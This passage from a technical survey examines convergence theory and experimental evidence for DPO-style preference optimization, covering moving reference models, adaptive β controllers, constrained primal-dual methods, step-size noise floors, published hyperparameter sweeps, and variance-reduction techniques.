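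Wang proves that when the anchor moves, the loss falls between anchor updates, but does not prove that it falls across them. For two responses, copying the policy into the anchor resets the loss to log 2, however well the policy has learned. If the target never changes, each completed phase also multiplies the odds again, as in the drifting example.

The experiments used small networks, with a hard anchor update every five epochs out of 80. The score is the anchored probability of the best of four candidates:

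| Training or test condition | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Shifted test inputs | 0.706 | 0.698 |

Updating the reference during training did better in three of the four conditions. However, the score depends on the policy's probabilities relative to the reference's, so it does not directly measure how often the policy would choose the best candidate. With an updated reference, it mostly measures what the policy has learned since the reference last changed.

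Wang also compared a fixed anchor with a running average of the policy in two simulated robot tasks, where a small network learned from a trained teacher. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 279 with the fixed anchor and 167 with the averaged one. On Hopper, it was 177 with the fixed anchor and 856 with the averaged one. Results varied widely across the five runs per task, and the HalfCheetah teacher's return was 8,477, so neither student learned that task well. These tests do not support a general preference for either kind of anchor.

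*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a DPO variant that also rewards well-structured reasoning and can use either a fixed reference or a slowly averaged one. Its statistical analysis covers how to weight uncertain pairs, not how the reference moves.

### Adjusting β by feedback

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, keep the reference fixed and change β. Their aim is to stop the sigmoid weight σ(−z) from fading as margins grow. Once this weight, computed from the average margin in a batch, falls to a chosen threshold, the method begins to adjust β at every step:

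βₖ₊₁ = βₖ exp(−η(βₖmₖ − z*)).

Here mₖ is the batch's average margin, z* is the target for the scaled margin and η sets how fast β adjusts. If the scaled margin is above the target, β falls. With z* = 0.4, the target sigmoid weight is about 0.40.

For a constant positive margin m, the rule has a rest point at β = z*/m. Writing the rule in terms of log β and linearizing it there shows that each step multiplies a small error by 1 − ηz*. The error shrinks if and only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which gives the condition

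0 < ηz* < 2.

For z* = 0.4, η must therefore be below 5. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.96 and the error halves about every 17 steps. Qu and colleagues tested the prediction on a dataset of dialogue preferences. Values of η from 0.3 to 1 kept the weight near its target, η = 5 caused large fluctuations, and η = 8 did not track the target reliably.

In training, the margin changes, so the rest point moves. If eₖ is the error in log β at step k, the tracking bound is

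|eₖ| ≤ ρ^(k−T) |e_T| + δ/(1 − ρ).

The constant ρ is slightly above |1 − ηz*|, and δ is the most that the logarithm of the rest point can change in one step. The first term of the bound decays, while the second remains as long as the margin keeps changing. The bound holds only if the error is small at step T and the margin changes gradually. For example, if the margin grows by 1% per step and η = 0.1, the scaled margin settles at 0.4 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.5.

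### When the controller works and the policy diverges

The proof takes the sequence of margins as given. Qu and colleagues state that it covers the controller's tracking but not the joint convergence of β and the policy. The one-pair model shows how much these two properties can differ.

Suppose 90% of raters agree on a pair, and the policy trains on many individual labels. The reversed labels count negatively, so if the pair's unscaled margin is m, the average over labels is 0.8m. A controller that keeps the average scaled margin at 0.4 therefore keeps the pair's own scaled margin, βm, at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The DPO loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 2.2, so every policy update widens m, but the controller then lowers β and the scaled margin never gets closer to 2.2. If the controller tracks its target exactly, m grows like 0.745√t and reaches about 745 at t = 1,000,000, whereas a fixed β of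 0.1 would hold it at 22.

There is no longer a finite minimum, even though the controller's theoretical guarantee still holds. If fewer than about 72% of raters agree, an active controller instead keeps raising β, and the policy returns to the reference. The two processes balance only at about 72% agreement. A one-epoch run stops long before either limit, but these calculations show that stable control of β is not evidence that the policy will settle.

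### Gains over DPO and preset schedules

On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3 8B. Qu and colleagues also tried schedules fixed in advance that started and ended at the same β as the LSC-DPO run. For the Llama model, a cosine schedule reached 19.1%, a linear one 19.7% and an exponential one 20.3%, so the final value of β does not explain the gain.

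Feedback may not explain it either, because the controller started at step 84, while the preset schedules changed β from the beginning. Replaying the β values from an LSC-DPO run as a preset schedule, with the data in a different order, would separate the effect of feedback from that of timing.

The method's clearest benefit is tolerance of a badly chosen starting β. For Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rates were:

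| Starting β | DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| 0.80 | 6.6% | 15.2% |

A large starting β makes the sigmoid weight fall quickly before the controller can respond. Qu and colleagues added up the weight lost in this period and raised the later target to compensate. This increased the win rate by 1.9 to 5.1 points for the four larger starting values of β, and narrowed the range of win rates among them from 4.4 points to 1.8.

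The choice of judge may matter more than any of these changes. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rescore the checkpoints from the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues list scores of 3.2% for SFT and 15.9% for DPO under an older judge. If changing the judge can reverse the order of SFT and DPO, a gain of a few points under one judge is weak evidence of better responses.

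### Multipliers for safety constraints

A developer may want the most helpful policy whose expected harm stays below a threshold. The usual method subtracts λ times a measure of harm from the reward. It raises λ when expected harm is above the threshold and lowers λ, though never below zero, when expected harm is below it. Like an adaptive β, λ changes along with the policy.

This problem fits the two-timescale theorem better than a drifting reference does. With one score per response and a fixed reference, the KL penalty gives a unique best policy for every λ. Raising λ lowers that policy's expected cost at a rate equal to the cost's variance divided by β. So if the cost varies and some policy is strictly safe, a slowly changing λ moves towards a single value.

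Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, use a nested loop instead. They first run ordinary DPO on helpfulness preferences. In each later round, they train a policy to completion at the current λ, using cost preferences and the implicit reward from the first model. Raters then label samples from that policy as safe or unsafe, and the cost estimated from these labels determines the next λ.

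After K rounds, the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint are both of order 1/√K, plus errors from estimating costs and from limited coverage. Halving the 1/√K term takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not the last one. It also assumes a finite table of responses, and Du and colleagues leave neural policies to future work. In their experiments, they either fixed λ or adjusted it with an existing cost model, starting from a model trained with λ = 2.

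Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* why convergence guarantees often cover only the average of the iterates. Suppose x tries to raise the product xy and y tries to lower it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. The average of their positions can converge even though the latest position keeps moving away from the solution.

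That example leaves out the KL penalty, which damps the rotation. A similar penalty can be added by changing the objective to xy − κx²/2, where κ sets its strength. For moderate steps in x, simultaneous updates converge whenever the step size for y is below κ. With κ = 0.1 and step sizes of 0.2 for both variables, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 1% per step. Reducing only y's step size to 0.05 makes the distance shrink by 0.5% per step. Slowing the updates to y, the multiplier, is therefore enough for convergence in this model, and two-timescale methods rely on the same remedy.

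Li and colleagues use a different remedy, called optimism. In each round, the method first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous prediction, then uses those predictions for the actual updates. In the undamped game with steps of 0.1, this turns the 0.5% growth into 0.5% shrinkage. They prove that the last policy converges when the policy can be any distribution over responses and each update is solved exactly. The theorem requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that satisfies the constraints by a positive margin, and a reference that gives every response at least a fixed positive probability.

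For parameterized policies, the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on estimation error and on how well the policy class can represent the solution. The reference stays fixed throughout. The policy and multiplier can use equal step parameters, so the method runs in a single loop without separate timescales.

### A penalty that fades slowly

Bilevel methods have an outer variable that determines the reward and an inner policy that responds to it. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) update everything in one loop. Their inner problem includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes its solution unique and easier to approach. They decrease the bonus's weight over time so that the final solution solves the original problem.

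The proof uses separate timescales for the bonus weight, the outer variable, the policies, their value estimates and a further coefficient. The weight must fall slowly enough for the policies to track their changing targets. The proof shows convergence to a stationary point of the outer objective, which need not be the best solution. LSC-DPO lacks this kind of joint analysis.

Removing the bonus greatly increases the number of samples the method needs. Bringing the squared gradient down to ε takes on the order of ε^(−10) samples, ignoring logarithms, compared with ε^(−3) if the bonus stays constant. Halving ε therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples if the bonus is removed and eight times as many if it stays constant. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to write happy tweets, and their method found a better solution than the baselines, but the theorem covers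 a finite table of states and actions and does not extend to that network.

Most earlier methods in this area use nested loops, and only two of the ten that Zeng and colleagues list run in a single loop. Nested methods require a target accuracy in advance, which determines how long each inner loop runs. Running the method longer does not improve the result beyond that target.

### Which proofs cover a moving reference

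| Work | What changes besides the policy | Structure of the method | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadevan and colleagues | Any slow quantity | Two timescales | Convergence of both, under the stated conditions |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reward and bonus weight | Five timescales | A finite table of states and actions |
| Du and colleagues | Constraint multiplier | Nested loops | A finite table of responses, for a random round's policy |
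| Li and colleagues | Constraint multiplier | Single loop, no required separation | Any distribution; with parameters, a neighbourhood of the optimum |
| Wang | Anchor | Separate phases | Progress within each phase |
| Qu and colleagues | β | Single loop | Tracking of β for given margins |
| Qi and colleagues | A second module | Alternating updates with swaps | A lower limit on regret |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Reference | Updates every step or every τ steps | No convergence theorem |

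Only the first two are multiple-timescale proofs, and neither treats DPO. Magnetic Preference Optimization, discussed earlier, has a guarantee with a changing reference, but only for policies that can represent every update. None of these results covers a neural policy trained by DPO with a changing reference.

Pulling the reference back towards its starting point could prevent the drift, and weight decay could keep the parameters bounded. The second condition is harder to meet, because it requires that training with any frozen reference have only one stationary point and reach it from any initial parameters. A deep network can have many stationary points with different policies. As the reference moves, the stationary point that training follows can disappear or become unstable, and the policy can then jump to that of another stationary point, however slowly the reference changes.

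## Which step sizes and variance reductions help

A policy cannot converge while random differences between batches keep moving it, even if the reference model and β are fixed. Developers can reduce this movement by taking smaller steps or making each gradient estimate less noisy.

### The noise floor

Take the loss θ²/2, which has curvature 1 and its minimum at zero, and suppose that the gradient noise ξ has variance 1. SGD with a constant step size a then gives

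θₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)θₖ + aξₖ₊₁.

Each step multiplies the variance V of θ by (1 − a)² and adds a². The two effects balance when V = (1 − a)²V + a², so in the long run

V = a/(2 − a).

The noise floor is 0.053 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.026 at 0.05. Halving the step size roughly halves the floor, but the influence of the starting point takes about twice as long to fade. Averaging over B pairs per step divides the floor by B without slowing convergence, though each step takes B times as much computation.

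DPO on a single pair behaves similarly if raters disagree. In the model with one score per response, the curvature and the label noise are both proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. The two largely cancel, so the long-run variance of the scaled margin z is about β²a for any p. With β = 0.1 and a = 10 (a realistic step for this two-parameter model but not for a network), z has a standard deviation of 0.32. The unscaled margin has a standard deviation of 3.2, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 24.

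### What decay adds

With a step size of 1/k, θ in the quadratic example is the average of all the noise so far, and its variance is 1/k. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this special case is the law of large numbers. The variance is 0.05 after 20 steps and 0.001 after 1,000, and it continues to fall toward zero.

When the step size follows the usual linear decay from a small value a to zero over K steps, the final variance in the quadratic example is about 0.44√(a/K). For a = 0.1 and K = 2,000, this is 0.003, about one seventeenth of the variance floor for a constant step size of 0.1.

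A checkpoint saved partway through the schedule gets little of this benefit. After 600 steps of the 2,000-step schedule, the variance is still 0.036, while a schedule planned for 600 steps would end at 0.006.

If a loss has no finite minimum, using a smaller or decaying step size does not give it one. On a unanimous pair, step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions guarantee that the margin grows forever, because their sum is infinite. A linear schedule stops the margin from growing, but the final value depends on the schedule. In the one-pair model with β = 0.1, constant steps that add up to t = 10,000 give a margin of 53. Linear decay from the same initial step over the same number of steps gives 46.

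### Early stopping as a limit on movement

The parameters cannot move further than the sum of the step sizes times the largest gradient. With Adam, each weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate per step. In the main runs of Mahadik and colleagues, the learning rate rises for the first tenth of about 2,031 steps and then falls linearly. With a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, the rates add up to about 0.001, so a typical weight can move by roughly that much at most.

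Doubling the peak learning rate, the number of pairs or the number of epochs doubles this limit on how far the policy can move. A low learning rate, a small dataset and early stopping therefore restrain the policy in much the same way. They limit how far an unbounded margin can grow in a run, but they don't change where the loss has its minimum.

*Olmo 3* reports that performance peaked and then fell as the amount of preference data increased, with the peak at different amounts for different tasks. The developers therefore tuned the learning rate and dataset size together to control the total amount of optimization.

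Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that a checkpoint with a higher DPO evaluation loss can have a better win rate. Mahadik and colleagues scored the settings chosen by lowest validation loss from 0 (the best available setting) to 1 (the worst). The average score across five model sizes was 0.53 on all benchmarks combined, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

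Benchmark scores from partial runs were more useful. The ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking, with coefficients ranging from 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at that point also finished first. Developers can therefore use short runs to discard bad settings, even though the learning rate is still high at that stage.

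### Published sweeps

The clearest published evidence on total movement comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models based on Llama 3.1. Its developers trained an early checkpoint on UltraFeedback with length-normalized DPO and a batch size of 32:

| Learning rate | Epochs | β | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5 | 56.1 |
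| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 5 | 57.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 10 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 15 | 55.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 2 | 46.8 |

At β = 5 and the higher learning rate, training for one epoch improved on the starting model, but training for three left the model worse than it started. Gradient noise is an unlikely cause. If these runs used the linear schedule of the final recipe, tripling their length should have lowered the final noise, by a factor of about 1.7 in the quadratic example. More probably, the policy moved too far. Three epochs at a fifth of the learning rate, which allows less movement than the best run, gave a small gain. A stronger penalty also limited the damage, but with β = 15 the model was no better than before DPO.

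The best learning rate depends on the data and the model. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, training at 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave a higher score than training at 2 × 10⁻⁷ on one mixture of preference data (72.7 to 71.2) and a lower score on another (71.1 to 74.4). According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 models needed much higher rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives a rule of thumb from training the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with APO-zero, a relative of DPO. The best learning rate was about a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and higher rates hurt the model's extended reasoning. Results were mostly stable across datasets of 2,000 to 340,000 preference pairs, but extended reasoning got worse beyond 100,000. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so this decline is also consistent with a limit on how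 far training can usefully move the model.

In the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst settings for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differed by about 295 Elo points, which gives the better model an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. The worst settings left the model rated below its SFT checkpoint. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the estimated best learning rate for chat fell as model size increased.

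Settings also transferred badly between datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting on the main dataset was the worst of the nine Mahadik and colleagues compared on UltraFeedback, where the larger models did best at the highest rate tested, 4 × 10⁻⁶. They present this as sensitivity to the preference data, but the difference in run length may explain part of the change. Their UltraFeedback runs had only about 469 steps, over which the learning rates at 4 × 10⁻⁶ add up to about 0.0009, close to the total for a rate of 10⁻⁶ over 2,031 steps. Training on a random 60,000 pairs from the main dataset would test this explanation.

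Differences between random seeds make small gains hard to interpret. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with one seed. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training the best setting with five seeds and keeping the best run, as in Tülu 3. If the seeds differ only by chance, the best of five runs will score on average 1.16 standard deviations above a typical run. In the same sweep, training on part of a dataset of 264,806 pairs was usually slightly better than training on all of it.

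Theory explains the general pattern in these sweeps but cannot give the exact numbers. It also predicts that a larger batch allows a larger step at the same noise level. The sweeps do not test this, because Tülu 3's ablations changed the batch size only when they also changed the algorithm, and Mahadik and colleagues kept it at 128.

### Noise from labels

Gradient noise in DPO comes mainly from the labels, the choice of pairs, and any error in the log-probabilities. The labels' contribution is easiest to see at the start of training, when z = 0. A label v of 1 or 0 then multiplies the gradient of the margin by β(v − ½). If a share p of raters prefer the first response, this factor has mean β(p − ½) and variance β²p(1 − p).

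| Share preferring the first response | Mean push | Variance | Labels needed for the mean to equal its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25β² | no number is enough |
| 55% | 0.05β | 0.2475β² | 99 |
| 60% | 0.1β | 0.24β² | 24 |
| 75% | 0.25β | 0.1875β² | 3 |
| 90% | 0.4β | 0.09β² | 1 |

A single label always pushes with strength β/2. Noise makes up most of that push when the two responses are nearly tied, and less than half when one is clearly preferred. Collecting several labels per pair reduces the noise. Replacing the label with a reward model's estimated probability removes this noise, but any error in the estimate becomes a bias that further training cannot average out.

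Discarding near-ties also reduces gradient noise, but it pushes DPO towards a more extreme policy. Raters contradict one another most often on these pairs, and their contradictions keep DPO's margins finite.

### Noise from the choice of pairs

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that proposed PRO), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of the preference probability p over pairs of responses sampled from the model. Swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p, so the mean is ½ and the variance is the average of (p − ½)². It is zero if all the responses are equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is close to 0 or 1 for almost every pair.

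Their main theorem bounds the length of a prompt's DPO gradient by

C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C grows with β, the response length and the sensitivity of the model's scores to its parameters. The theorem computes p from the policy's own implicit rewards, which causes a problem at the start of training. The policy then equals the reference, so p is ½ for every pair and the bound is zero. But the DPO gradient is not zero if the labels favour some responses over others, so the theorem cannot hold for ordinary labelled data.

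A similar bound does hold at the start if p is the true share of raters. The average squared push on the margin is then β² times the preference variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prompt's gradient is at most the product of β, the square root of the preference variance, and the root-mean-square length of the margin's gradient. This supports the idea behind the method, since prompts with little preference variance cannot produce a large average gradient. However, high preference variance does not guarantee a large or useful gradient, because it only raises the upper bound.

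In practice, the team estimates preference variance from five responses and a fixed reward model. A second theorem covers this case by adding error terms inside the bound. One is twice the largest gap between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score. This term can easily exceed 0.25, the maximum preference variance, and the bound then barely helps to tell prompts apart.

The experiments compared training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, a random half and the lowest half. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

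| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half did best every time, beating a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points, though the smallest leads could be chance. Training loss also fell faster and further on the highest half, but this is weak evidence of better learning because clear preferences are easier to fit.

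In another test, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original labels and trained on only the tenth of prompts with the highest preference variance. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all the prompts. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the full run took about ten times as many steps at the same peak learning rate. They checked the full run only every 2,000 steps and may have missed an earlier peak. They did not report a run on a random tenth of the prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from selecting prompts and how much from stopping early.

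The pairs with the widest reward gap are not always the best for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares different rejected responses for a Llama instruct model, always with the highest-reward response as the chosen one. The length-controlled win rate was 43.1% when the rejected response was the one with the lowest reward, 48.1% when it was two standard deviations below the mean reward, and 44.1% when it was three below. If label noise were the only factor, the widest gap would be best. But the calculation above leaves out the margin's gradient, and a very bad response may also be an unlikely one. Lowering the probability of unlikely responses causes the most squeezing.

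### An auxiliary preference model

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). VRPO first trains a more flexible preference model, which does not have to satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption. For each recorded pair, it subtracts the loss that this auxiliary model predicts, then adds back the model's average predicted loss on new pairs sampled from the reference. If the reference also generated the recorded responses, the two corrections cancel on average, so the expected loss does not change.

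A gradient's variance is the average variance due to labels plus the variance of the mean gradient from pair to pair. The correction affects only the second part, which comes from the choice of pairs. With a perfect auxiliary model and enough new samples, it removes that part.

Ye and colleagues prove that when the reward-based model is wrong, their estimate of the best parameters has lower variance than the usual one, and the resulting policy is closer to optimal. When the model is right, every pair's mean gradient is already zero at the optimum, so to leading order there is no gain. The theorem compares exact minimizers across random datasets, so it does not cover noise during SGD. One of its remainder terms grows with the number of parameters and is small only if there are far more pairs than parameters, which is not the case for a language model.

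The corrected loss can also push margins further. With DPO's logistic loss, the terms for a recorded pair simplify to −(v − q)z, where q is the auxiliary model's probability for the first response. The push v − q stays the same as z grows, whereas DPO's shrinks. Only the new pairs limit the margin, and they almost never include the same two long responses. Ye and colleagues reported exploding gradients with the logistic loss on dialogue data and used a hinge loss instead, although its push on a recorded pair does not shrink to zero either.

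On that dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the hinge loss does not explain VRPO's gain. VRPO's improvement was modest on forum-post summaries.

Lower variance may not be the main reason for these results. In a synthetic test on film reviews, the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, so theory predicted that VRPO would perform about as well as DPO, but it did better. VRPO also trains on new responses that the auxiliary model has in effect labelled, which could help by improving coverage. Training DPO on the same responses, labelled by the same model, would separate the effect of the added data from that of lower variance.

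### Noise in the log-probabilities

An ordinary language model calculates a response's log-probability exactly by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in hidden tokens, and an exact calculation would take it a lot of computation. Instead, it estimates a lower bound on the log-probability by hiding random tokens in the response and measuring how well it predicts them. DPO needs four such estimates per preference pair, one for each of the two responses under each of two models.

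The second method, VRPO, reduces the noise in these estimates. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method, separates this noise from the variance due to the data, and proves that the variance of the estimated z bounds both the bias and the extra variance that the noise adds to the loss. The bias arises because the loss is curved. At z = 0, noise with a small variance s² raises the average loss by about s²/8, and a larger batch does not remove this error.

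The method has three parts:

- **Budget.** It averages n masked samples for each estimate, which reduces the variance in proportion to 1/n.
- **Allocation.** It draws each sample at a different masking level. Several samples at one level would share the error from that choice of level.
- **Shared noise.** It uses the same masks for the policy and the reference. If their estimates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 0.02.

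The theorems show that these steps reduce variance without biasing the estimate of z, provided for the third that the two models' estimates are positively correlated. They do not show that training converges or that responses improve. Zhu and colleagues tested each part on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Masked samples | Variance of estimated z | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard |
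|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, all at one masking level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, without shared noise | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Going from one sample to eight added 3.2 points on GSM8K but took about eight times as much training compute. The paper's headline gain of 4.7 points is larger because it measures the final model's improvement over a model with no preference training.

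Benchmark scores follow variance only loosely, as the last row shows. Without shared noise, the variance was about a thousand times higher than in the matching run with four samples. But the GSM8K score was only 0.8 points lower, which is less than the benchmark's standard error of about one point, and the Arena-Hard score was 1.7 points higher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their method improves optimization directly and generalization only indirectly, and that the extra noise may expose the model to more varied data.
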